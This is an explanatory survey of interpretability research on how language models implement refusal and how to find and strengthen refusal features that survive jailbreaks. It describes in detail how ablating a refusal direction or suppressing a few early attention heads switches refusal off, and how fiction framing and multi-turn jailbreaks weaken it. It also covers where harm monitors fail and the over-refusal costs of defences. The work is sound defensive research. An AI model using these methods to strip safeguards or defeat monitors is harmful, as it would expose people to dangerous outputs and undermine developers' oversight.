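# Finding and Strengthening Independent Refusal Features That Hold Up in Adversarial Conversations

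## How refusal works inside a model, and what the proposal asks for

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. At that stage it will continue almost any text, including a request for help with extortion. Developers then train it further, and part of this training teaches it to respond to such requests by writing that it can't help, a behaviour called refusal.

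Refusal often fails against jailbreaks, which Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes as clever prompts that induce a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. A jailbreak can fit in one message or take a whole conversation. Under one proposal for making refusal more robust, researchers would look for the internal features that produce refusal, identify those that manipulation does not switch off, strengthen them so that no single failure disables refusal, and then verify the result.

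The proposal belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring a model for signs of dangerous behaviour and modifying its internal mechanisms, both of which the proposal requires.

### What refusal training does

In the simplest version of refusal training, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until the refusal becomes the likely reply. Other versions show the model pairs of better and worse answers, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as a model that declines inappropriate or unsupported requests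 instead of complying indiscriminately.

These training methods reward the right output but don't specify how the model should compute a refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) contrasts this with traditional safety engineering, where designers make systems deny access when a part fails, as when a door stays locked after its card reader breaks. Lucas Beyer suggested in 2024 that models are likely to learn "a keyword-triggered shortcut" that switches them into a single refusal mode, because that is the easiest way to do well on safety data.

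*Different fine tuning objectives*, the forum post that quotes Beyer, summarises a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) on matched data with three training methods. The mechanism behind refusal changed with the method. In all three models, training on written-out reasoning produced a refusal direction unlike those from the other two methods. So two models that refuse the same requests may do so through different mechanisms, and may fail under different attacks.

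### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per vector.

A layer doesn't replace the vector it receives; it adds to it. First an attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block adds the result of processing the vector by itself. Writing $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$:

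$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, since every layer reads from it and adds to it. At the last token before the reply, it contains what the layers have computed about the request. The end of the network turns it into probabilities for the first token of the reply.

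The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model encodes many high-level concepts as directions in the 4,096-dimensional space of its activations. Each direction usually mixes many coordinates, and how far an activation extends along it gives the strength of the concept. This idea is more useful than assuming that each coordinate or neuron stands for one concept. Sharkey and colleagues explain that single neurons respond to several kinds of feature at once, and that attention heads are no easier to interpret.

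In a two-dimensional example, the activation is (3, 4) and the arrow is (1, 0), which has length one. The reading along the arrow is 3. Adding two copies of the arrow strengthens the concept and gives (5, 4). Subtracting the concept's whole contribution removes it and gives (0, 4). Both edits leave the second number unchanged because it measures the direction at right angles to the arrow. This is why an edit to one direction can in principle leave the rest of the model's computation alone.

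### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and most later work starts from their method. They had first searched for a "refusal circuit" made of individual neurons and attention heads, as they describe in their forum preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They found the circuit's rough outlines but gained little insight from it, so they moved up to the level of features.

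To find the direction they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, with 32 more of each for choosing among candidates. They ran every instruction through the model and recorded the activations at the tokens that follow the instruction, where the model has read the whole request and has not yet begun its reply. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

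Here $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation for instruction $t$ at layer $l$ and token position $i$. The difference-in-means averages out whatever varies from one instruction to the next, such as topic and length, and the subtraction cancels whatever all instructions share, leaving the systematic difference between the two sets. Each combination of layer and position yields a candidate, and the researchers kept the one that performed best on the held-out instructions.

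A difference between two sets of prompts need not be a cause of anything. It might record that harmful prompts tend to use blunter verbs. Hence two tests, both of which intervene on the model while it runs. The first is addition. The experimenter adds the direction at its own layer, at every token, while the model reads a harmless instruction:

$$x^{(l)\prime} = x^{(l)} + r^{(l)}$$

If the model now refuses, the direction is enough to produce refusal. The second test is ablation, which removes the direction at every layer and every token while the model reads a harmful instruction. With $\hat{r}$ for the direction scaled to length one:

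$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

The term $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is the component of the activation $x$ along the direction $\hat{r}$, and multiplying it by $\hat{r}$ gives the part of the activation to subtract. If the model then complies with a request it had refused, its refusal depended on that direction.

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. In every model, they found one direction that stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions when removed and made it refuse harmless ones when added. In a later replication on Llama-3.1-8B, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, removing the direction gave an attack success rate of 97%, and adding it made the model refuse 99 of 100 harmless instructions.

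Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer, as scored by a judge, which may be a person, a second model or a list of phrases. The choice of judge affects the result. The replication used a list of refusal phrases, which flagged 15 of the 100 harmless instructions as refused before any intervention, but reading the answers showed that none were refusals. The model had written, for example, "I don't see a list" when the user had forgotten to supply one. The 3% of ablated answers that counted as refusals were also compliant, but contained words such as "cannot". An answer that isn't a refusal still may not help someone do harm, and Anthropic argues that benchmarks should measure whether it would.

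Arditi and colleagues report a result that bears on whether refusal can have more than one source. They permanently removed the refusal direction from the models and scored them on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of the requests with its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the top of a conversation) and 74.8% without it. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 22.6% with the system prompt and 79.9% without it. One reading is that the explicit safety instructions in Llama 2's system prompt let it refuse by some route that didn't depend on the removed direction, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

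The researchers who identified a single refusal direction call their method an existence proof, more a sign that such a direction exists than a study of how best to extract it. They also say it is unclear what the direction represents. They named it for its effect on refusal, but it might equally represent harm or danger. Others have since revised the single-direction account. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several independent directions that control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal.

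### Sparse autoencoders and probes

Difference-in-means requires the researcher to decide in advance which two sets of prompts to compare. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works the other way round. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, and researchers then try to work out what each item, or latent, responds to. In the version that Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, use, the latents for an activation $h$ are

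$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})\big)$$

where TopK keeps the 50 largest values and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Each latent has its own direction, a column of the matrix that turns latents back into activations, and a researcher can add or ablate it just like the refusal direction. Doing so to change behaviour is steering.

A probe is simpler still. It is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that predicts one property from an activation, such as whether the request is harmful. Probes need little enough compute to run during a conversation. But even a probe that predicts a property perfectly may rely on information the model never uses, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems. Testing whether the model's behaviour depends on that information requires an intervention.

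### Harm spread over a conversation

In the experiments so far, the whole harmful request is in one message, but an adversarial dialogue spreads it over several. *D-Judge* (2026), a paper on defending against such dialogues, gives a general definition in which an attacker pursues a harmful goal $Q$ through a series of messages $Q_1, Q_2, \dots, Q_n$, and the model replies with $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n$. Each message and its reply may look benign by themselves, but the last reply contains the harmful content.

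A filter that judges messages one at a time can catch little here, since a student or a novelist might have sent any of them. Sometimes the user's intent is obvious and the user pressures the model instead, for example by adding that a truly helpful assistant would trust them. Wang and colleagues tested this pressure separately from plain requests and found that a model's results on the two can differ.

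Attention blocks bring in information from every earlier token, so the activation at the sixth turn of a conversation depends on the previous five. Its component along the refusal direction can drift as the conversation goes on, even if the model would have flatly refused the last message had it come first. The 2024 direction came from single instructions, so it is not guaranteed to work the same way twenty messages in.

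### The proposal as five claims

Parts of the proposal have appeared elsewhere. A LessWrong post, *Interpreting the effects of jailbreak prompts in LLMs*, sets out a plan to identify refusal features, test whether jailbreak prompts weaken them, steer those features to reinforce the model's alignment, and check the effect on benign prompts. Redarc Labs, a small nonprofit, sought funding for a similar programme on the crowdfunding site Manifund under the title *Finding and defending the attention circuits that make LLMs jailbreakable*. The programme would trace the components that different attacks, including conversational ones, exploit, repeat the search in a second model family, and build a defence from the findings. The closest published statement is the principle that Coalson and Hong call fail-closed alignment, under which refusal should run through several independent pathways so that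 it still works if some of them fail.

Put together, these plans rest on five claims:

Claim 1: Researchers can find the features that produce refusal.

Claim 2: Some of these features are independent of each other.

Claim 3: Some of them persist when a user manipulates the model over a conversation.

Claim 4: Developers can strengthen the persistent ones without ruining the model.

Claim 5: Someone can verify that the strengthened model refuses as intended.

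Each of these can fail. The 2024 result by itself establishes only a version of the first, and even that may not hold for every model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a search through directions, subspaces, layers and attention heads that found no compact cause of refusal in the models it covers. The refusal signal was readable but spread out, and no intervention turned refusals of harmful requests into coherent compliance without comparable damage to ordinary behaviour. The two findings need not conflict, because the models were different from those of 2024. But together they mean that a developer can't assume a given model has a refusal feature small enough to work on.

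Two refusal directions are representationally independent if ablating one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Directions at right angles can fail this test, because later layers may compute one from the other. Features are redundant if each can produce refusal when the others are disabled. The proposal ultimately depends on redundancy, and independence is the reason to expect that redundancy to last. Current models seem to lack redundancy. When Coalson and Hong ablated a single direction in four models, attack success on 200 harmful prompts rose sharply, despite any other refusal features those models had. The proposal could still work, since training might create redundant features, but the task would then be to build them rather than find them.

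A refusal feature can fail to persist in two ways. Its reading may collapse under manipulation, so that the model no longer detects anything to refuse, or the reading may hold steady while the model complies anyway. The standard refusal direction is vulnerable to the first failure even without a long conversation, since all six jailbreak methods that Coalson and Hong examined lowered its activation, by as much as 83%. The strongest form of persistence is invariance, meaning that a feature keeps both its reading and its effect on behaviour across every conversation in a stated class. Invariance is hard to achieve because attackers deliberately change the data, and Anthropic warns of a substantial risk that monitors built on activations will fail when the data changes.

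Strengthening refusal can go wrong in at least three ways, and the crudest is that it damages the model. When the Llama-3.1-8B replication rescaled the refusal direction and added it too strongly, the model answered every prompt by repeating the word "prohibited". *Different fine tuning objectives* reports more gradual damage in one version of Llama. As the researchers steered it harder toward safety, its accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% and then to zero, while Gemma's stayed roughly level. No training method they tried produced refusal that was at once well distributed, possible to strengthen without loss of ability, and correctable by small edits.

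Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, is less dramatic and probably more common. Researchers measure it with sets such as XSTest, whose prompts resemble harmful requests but are safe in intent. In Coalson and Hong's comparisons, one rival defence cut the average attack success rate on Llama 2 7B from 14.2% to 2.2%, but it also cut the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered from 72% to 30%. An attack success rate is therefore of little use without an over-refusal figure, since a model that refuses everything would score 0%.

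Changing a feature as planned can also fail to make a model safer. Wang and colleagues suspected that some harmful compliance comes from sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, so they used an SAE latent to make three Qwen models learn less of it. In the largest model, sycophancy fell by 62.0% relative to ordinary training on the same sycophantic answers, but refusal of direct harmful requests rose by only 2.1%. In the smallest model, refusal fell, and random directions sometimes did as well as the chosen one. Yet when the same requests were followed by a line urging compliance, the largest model recovered about 95% of the refusal it had lost through sycophantic training. Control over a feature and control over refusal therefore need to be measured separately, with and without such pressure. Because the feature was for sycophancy, the result doesn't show that strengthening a refusal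 feature would have the same problem.

Verification has all of these difficulties, and it must also account for adaptive attackers, who study a defence and design new attacks around it. Testing a defence against six known attacks, or any other fixed benchmark, can't show whether it would withstand such an attacker. The Manifund proposal reports that its early defence cut the success rate of one automated attack on a Qwen model from 66% to 33%, with no false alarms on benign prompts. It lists an adaptive attacker breaking the defence among the ways the project could fail.

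## Finding candidate refusal features

Difference-in-means, the method of Arditi and colleagues, is the natural first step with a new model because it needs only two sets of prompts and no training. But it gives only one direction, and the proposal requires several features that hold up under manipulation. To find them, a developer also has to determine where in the prompt to read them and whether the direction includes concepts unrelated to refusal. The developer then has to identify the smaller parts that make up the direction and test which of them stay active when an attack succeeds.

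### Choosing the token position

Chat software wraps each user message in a template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The same few tokens therefore follow every request. The model can attend to the whole request at each of these tokens, so a researcher could read activations at any of them.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared two token positions, the last in the instruction and the last in the template. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful instructions without the template tokens, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

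*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* sorted plain requests, with no jailbreaks among them, into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones it answered served as reference clusters. The other two groups were the model's mistakes, which make the test informative because harmfulness and refusal don't coincide in them. At the last instruction token, activations for harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the harmful cluster, and those for harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the last template token, activations instead grouped by whether the model refused. According to the paper's forum write-up, the researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, and the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness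 in every model.

A harmfulness direction is the average of the harmful cluster minus the average of the harmless cluster, both taken at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is about 0.1, so the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

The researchers note that the clusters could have another explanation. The template tokens may also encode harmfulness, and the model may have misjudged the harmfulness of the requests it got wrong. The usual addition test can't settle this because adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects.

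Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so that a harmful request called for a word of agreement. In the example on their slides, the model answers "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No".

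The bomb example is the more telling of the two. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding more of it should have made the model surer that the request was harmful. Instead, the model denied it. The 2024 work had left open whether the refusal direction might represent harm, and this result is evidence against that. It also makes the direction look rather shallow. In the comments under the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. One of the researchers replied that the direction may work by directly eliciting words that mean refusal, and that whether models have any higher-level concept of declining is an open question.

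Harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do, so a single harmfulness direction averages over several. Some jailbreaks also lowered the refusal reading while leaving the harmfulness reading high. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a monitor called Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by whether its activations lie closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. It correctly classified 75% of persuasive jailbreaks of the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text.

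A later study supports the split between harm and refusal, but not Latent Guard as a monitor. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 open models with 38 ways of reading their activations. To separate harm from refusal, they used prompts that one model refused and another answered. For each pair of models, they computed a statistic that is exactly zero if the reading depends only on the prompt and positive if each model's reading follows its own decision. Latent Guard's reading scored 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token, compared with about 0.45 for the probability that a model's reply opens with a refusal. This suggests that the activations at the last instruction token do carry information largely separate from the model's decision.

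The disagreement test is useful because it reaches the same conclusion as the original clustering without relying on a weak step in that method. Zhao's team decided which harmful requests counted as "answered" at the instruction token by running the models without their template. When Mishra and colleagues repeated that step on 18 models, the replies mostly became incoherent instead of compliant.

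But the harm reading depended heavily on wording. Mishra's team assembled 2,248 requests with misleading wording, such as harmful requests in slang or with a legitimate-sounding justification, and harmless ones containing a violent word. They set each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. At that setting, the models' own refusals caught 32% of the harmful prompts, while Latent Guard, applied at the instruction token, caught only 23%. Llama Guard 3 and a classifier that uses only words and word pairs both ranked harm better than Latent Guard in all 15 models.

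One harmless prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but the reading at the instruction token flagged the prompt, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused it, and only the reading at the template token flagged the prompt, matching the model's mistake.

Moving the same monitor to the template token raised its catch rate to 44%. Most of that gain seems to come from refusals that the scoring missed. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list. When they audited 135 harmful prompts that were scored as answered, only 13 of the replies gave harmful help. The rest were mostly partial, sanitised or differently worded refusals.

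A harmfulness direction derived from a couple of hundred plain prompts is therefore likely to track alarming words in part. Better data helps somewhat. A linear probe trained on 2,000 varied examples of each kind no longer lost accuracy on persuasively framed harmful requests, although overall it did no better than a classifier that used only the text. Mishra's team read activations without intervening on them, so their results don't overturn the evidence from the inverted question.

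The layer matters as well as the token. At the template tokens, readings from the first 40% of the layers were as unrelated to the decision as those at the instruction token. The link to the decision began at around 40 to 50% of the model's depth and strengthened towards the end. A description of a candidate feature should therefore include both its token position and its layer, since "the refusal direction" may mostly reflect the prompt at one point in the network and the reply at another.

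### Optimising a direction

With difference-in-means, a researcher tests a direction's effects only after finding it. For some models, few of the directions found this way are usable. In Qwen 2.5 7B, just one combination of layer and token gave a direction that could induce refusal without large side effects.

Refusal Direction Optimization, which Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues introduced in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, turns the tests themselves into the search. The model's weights stay fixed. The procedure starts from a random vector $r$, measures how badly that vector performs as a refusal direction, and adjusts it step by step to reduce the error. The error, or loss, has three parts:

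$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\text{ablate}(r)}(p_{\text{harm}}),\, t_{\text{answer}}\big) + \lambda_{\text{add}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\text{add}(r)}(p_{\text{safe}}),\, t_{\text{refusal}}\big) + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(p_{\text{safe}})\,\|\,f_{\text{ablate}(r)}(p_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{safe}}$ are harmful and harmless prompts, and each $t$ is a target reply. CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the target reply a low probability.

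The ablation term is small when the model, with $r$ removed from its activations, answers a harmful prompt it would otherwise refuse.

The addition term is small when adding $r$ at one layer makes the model refuse a harmless prompt. Together, these two terms express the 2024 tests numerically.

The retention term penalises a direction $r$ if ablating it disturbs the model's normal answers. It measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's outputs on harmless prompts with and without the ablation. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Its closest equivalent in difference-in-means is discarding bad candidates at the end.

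The researchers gave the ablation and retention terms a weight of 1 and the addition term a weight of 0.2. In Llama 3 8B, the balance between ablation and addition hardly mattered, but both terms were necessary. Ablating the direction found with the addition term alone gave an attack success rate of only 20%, compared with over 80% for most mixtures. The results were more sensitive to the retention weight. In Qwen 2.5 3B, raising it to 4 reduced side effects with little loss of effectiveness, but above 4 the direction stopped controlling refusal.

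The training set had 1,184 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. Each prompt also needed target replies in the model's own style, since some models refuse with an apology and others with a lecture. The researchers generated these replies with the older difference-in-means method, ablating the direction to get answers and adding it to get refusals, 30 tokens at a time.

They compared the two methods on seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Ablating the optimised direction disabled refusal about as effectively as ablating the difference-in-means direction. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the attack success rates were 80.3% and 79.7%. But the optimised direction did less damage to performance on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions and was the one benchmark that the 2024 ablations had noticeably damaged. Gemma 2 9B normally scores 61.1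 on it, compared with 52.8 after ablation of the difference-in-means direction and 56.7 after ablation of the optimised one. Across the seven models, the loss was on average 40% smaller with the optimised direction, ranging from about 10% smaller in Qwen 2.5 3B to about 60% smaller in Qwen 2.5 14B.

The smaller loss from ablating the optimised direction suggests that part of the difference-in-means direction had to do with something other than refusal. A developer who strengthened the difference-in-means direction would strengthen that part too. The result on XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark, is more relevant to defenders, who want to strengthen refusal rather than ablate it. At any given rate of over-refusal, the optimised direction led to more refusals of harmful requests than the difference-in-means direction did.

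The method's main weakness is that every target reply derives from the difference-in-means direction, so the search may favour similar directions. The researchers acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may limit how distinct the mechanisms they find can be, and suggest more varied targets or a judge that scores whole replies. Optimisation also returns a vector with no indication of what it means. It can return any vector that has the right effects, even if the model makes little use of it on ordinary prompts.

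### Breaking refusal into latents

Unlike optimisation, sparse autoencoders give a researcher a set of smaller parts, called latents, that they can try to interpret, but there are too many to examine easily. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoders used for the Llama model have eight latents for each number in an activation, or about 33,000 per layer. The researchers narrowed the latents down in two steps.

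Yeo's team first compared every latent's direction with the difference-in-means refusal direction and kept the ten most similar in each layer. They then estimated how much each of these contributes to refusal. The standard method is activation patching, in which a researcher runs a harmful prompt, replaces one activation with its value from another run, and measures how much the first word of the reply shifts from "I", as in "I can't", towards compliance. Patching each latent separately would take too long, so the team used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from the model's gradients. They kept the 20 latents with the largest estimated effects.

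Neither step was reliable by itself. Similarity to the refusal direction was enough in Llama but failed to find latents with a causal role in Gemma. Attribution without the first filter often picked irrelevant latents, since it uses only the first word of the reply and a refusal is longer than that. Combining the two steps came closest to the effect of steering with the full refusal direction. The researchers tested this by scaling the chosen latents to negative values and counting how often the models produced harmful answers on three standard sets of harmful requests. They had selected the latents on those same requests, so the test shows that the latents matter for those prompts, but not how well the selection generalizes to new ones.

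Yeo and colleagues then separated harm from refusal by running the selection separately for seven categories of harmful request. They called the latents that appeared in all seven categories refusal latents (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama), and those specific to some categories harm latents. They didn't use the automatically written descriptions of what each latent responds to, which can be wrong. Their method fits the earlier finding that harmfulness directions vary by category while refusal directions don't. But a latent for harm in general would also appear in every category, so the method would misclassify it as a refusal latent.

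If harm latents lie upstream of refusal latents, suppressing them should reduce the activation of the refusal latents. Suppressing the harm latents lowered that activation at the template tokens by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets with a hundred times as many latents lowered it by only 5% and 19%. So in these models, recognising harm leads to refusal at least partly through a link that researchers can locate.

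To see how an attack affects each group, the researchers took harmful requests paraphrased to look innocent and had GPT-4o rewrite them in plain terms. They kept the cases in which the model refused the plain version and compared the model's activations on the two versions.

| | Fall in refusal latents | Fall in harm latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, attack succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma, attack failed | 18% | 30% |
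| Llama, attack succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, attack failed | 10% | 5% |

In both models, the refusal latents' activation fell a lot in successful attacks and only a little in failed ones. The harm latents barely changed in Llama, which is the pattern that would favor the proposal, but they lost half their activation in Gemma. A developer couldn't assume from the Llama result that harm latents in another model would stay active. Attacks that left the request intact and appended words framing it as fiction or satire also suppressed the refusal latents, by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one example from Gemma, after such a word had suppressed the refusal latents, suppressing the harm latents as well made little further difference.

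Yeo's team also trained a probe on the refusal latents alone and reported that it generalises to attacks far better than a probe on full activations. The test was meant to show whether a probe could detect that refusal had switched off, so it included only successful attacks and counted "harmless" as the correct label. On these prompts the refusal-latent probe scored 0.85 in Gemma and 0.66 in Llama, while the full-activation probe scored 0.52 and 0.03. The full-activation probe scored so low in Llama because it still labelled nearly all the attacks harmful, as a safety monitor should. But a random baseline scored about the same by labelling almost everything harmful, so the low score isn't evidence that the probe is a good monitor. The result supports the claim that refusal latents clearly indicate whether the model is about to refuse, but not that they improve detection of harm.

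The approach works only for models that have a suitable autoencoder. The autoencoders in this study were trained on the base models, before any safety training. The researchers found that they transfer well, but some of the selected latents were not interpretable. The first filter also excludes any refusal mechanism that points away from the difference-in-means direction, which might include an independent second mechanism.

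### Selecting features that persist under attack

All the methods so far choose features using plain requests and consider attacks only afterwards, if at all. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, included behaviour under attack in their selection criteria. They selected among attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each attention block (32 per layer in Llama-3-8B).

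They started from the difference-in-means direction in a middle layer, layer 12 in Llama-3-8B and layer 14 in Llama-2-7B, and asked which earlier heads contribute to it. Leaving aside how a head divides its attention among the tokens, what it does to the information it collects is linear, a multiplication by fixed matrices. That makes it possible to trace a direction backwards, because for any matrix $W$

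$$\langle Wx,\, r\rangle = \langle x,\, W^{\top} r\rangle$$

The left side is the reading along $r$ after the multiplication, and the right side is the equal reading along $W^{\top}r$ before the multiplication. The researchers repeated this step from layer to layer to find, for each head, the direction in its output that feeds the later refusal signal. A head's score on a prompt is its reading along that direction at the end of the instruction.

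They then collected scores on three kinds of input: benign instructions, harmful instructions that the model refused, and attacks that succeeded. Each successful attack had to be paired with a refused request that had the same content. Roughly 10,000 attack attempts yielded only 378 such pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B.

To compare a head's scores on two kinds of input, Yin and colleagues used the overlap coefficient:

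$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\,dx$$

The coefficient is the area under both score distributions when each is drawn as a curve with a total area of 1 beneath it. It equals 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they never overlap. The researchers treated any value below 0.5 as a real difference.

They first kept the heads whose scores differed between benign and harmful requests, then compared those heads' scores on refused requests and successful attacks. They called the heads that scored lower under attack adversarially compromised, those that scored higher safety-aligned, and the rest, whose scores stayed roughly the same, harmful-salient. Of the 416 heads they analysed in Llama-3-8B, 21 were compromised, 17 safety-aligned and 80 harmful-salient. In Llama-2-7B, the counts were 20, 19 and 43 out of 480. Most of the compromised heads were in the first four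 layers, and most of the safety-aligned ones were in the middle layers.

These counts depend strongly on the cutoff. In Llama-3-8B, lowering it to 0.4 leaves 7 compromised and 8 safety-aligned heads, while raising it to 0.6 gives 45 and 51. The researchers report that their main conclusions hold across this range, but the set of heads in each group changes.

The evidence about the compromised heads is still strong. The researchers artificially suppressed them while the models read harmful requests that they normally refuse. In Llama-3-8B, attack success rose from about zero to 95.0% with 8 heads suppressed and to 99.5% with all 21. In Llama-2-7B it reached 83.7%. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen heads gave 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing a few early heads can therefore make refusal fail, although this doesn't show that real attacks work only this way.

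The evidence is weaker for the safety-aligned heads, which are the ones a defender would want to strengthen. Suppressing them during successful attacks lowered the average activation of heads in the middle layers by 14% in Llama-3-8B and 18% in Llama-2-7B. The researchers report no random-head control for this comparison, and they measured internal activation, not refusal. By the study's figures, the attacks had already lowered that activation by about 28% and 44% compared with the same requests in plain form, so only part of the original signal persists. These heads were also active while the model complied, and the experiment didn't test whether strengthening them would make it refuse.

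It is also unclear what the safety-aligned heads respond to. When the researchers divided each head's score among the prompt's tokens, the words of the harmful request affected compromised and safety-aligned heads almost equally. The difference came from the attack's wording, which lowered the compromised heads' scores and raised those of the safety-aligned heads. A head that responds to this wording may be detecting manipulation, or just an unusual style of prompt, more than harm. Harmless requests with the same attack wording would help tell these apart, but the selection didn't include any. The 80 harmful-salient heads may be better candidates for a developer looking for persistence in the plain sense, though the study ran no separate causal test on them.

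The researchers also built a detector that standardises each component's score against benign prompts, then averages the highest standardised scores. The detector's results below are macro-F1 scores, which average a measure of accuracy over the harmful and harmless classes and have a maximum of 1. Each figure is a weighted average over ten datasets.

| Model | Model's own refusals | Detector |
|---|---|---|
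| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |

WildGuard, a model trained specifically to classify harmful text, scored 0.880 on the same data. The detector's result is good for a method that needs no training beyond the choice of a few settings. However, it is weak evidence about the 17 safety-aligned heads, because the Llama-3-8B version averages 875 of the 1,055 candidate components. The detector also raises many false alarms on hard cases. It passed only 42% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because safety systems tend to reject them, though the model itself answered only 33%.

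This may not conflict with Mishra's finding that harm readings catch no more than the model's own refusals, because the two comparisons differ. Mishra's team fixed the number of false alarms, whereas Yin's detector used the threshold that gave the best score, and a monitor can catch more harm simply by flagging more prompts. Mishra's team also did not test a reader that pools hundreds of heads. Running Yin's detector at a matched false-alarm rate would show how much of its advantage remains.

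The tracing covers only attention heads and leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a model's parameters. It also summarises refusal as a single direction, and the main causal tests come from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. A smaller check on Llama-3-70B, using 40 pairs, found the same two types of head in similar places. But suppressing 8 compromised heads had almost no effect in that model, and reaching the same attack success required suppressing about 40. The larger model seems to spread this part of refusal over more components, which is mildly encouraging for the proposal.

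### Which method to use

Agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because several of them rely on the difference-in-means direction. Refusal Direction Optimization uses it to produce target replies, Yeo's team used it to filter latents, and Yin's team traced it back to heads. If difference-in-means misses a second route to refusal in some model, the others may well miss it too. The harmfulness direction is the partial exception, because it comes from a different token and passed its own causal test. The easiest protection is to try several starting points, for example by building separate refusal directions for different categories of harm or by writing the target replies without the difference-in-means direction.

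| Aim | Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a first refusal direction | Difference-in-means at the template tokens | Harmful and harmless prompts | Can carry unrelated concepts, and some models yield few usable directions |
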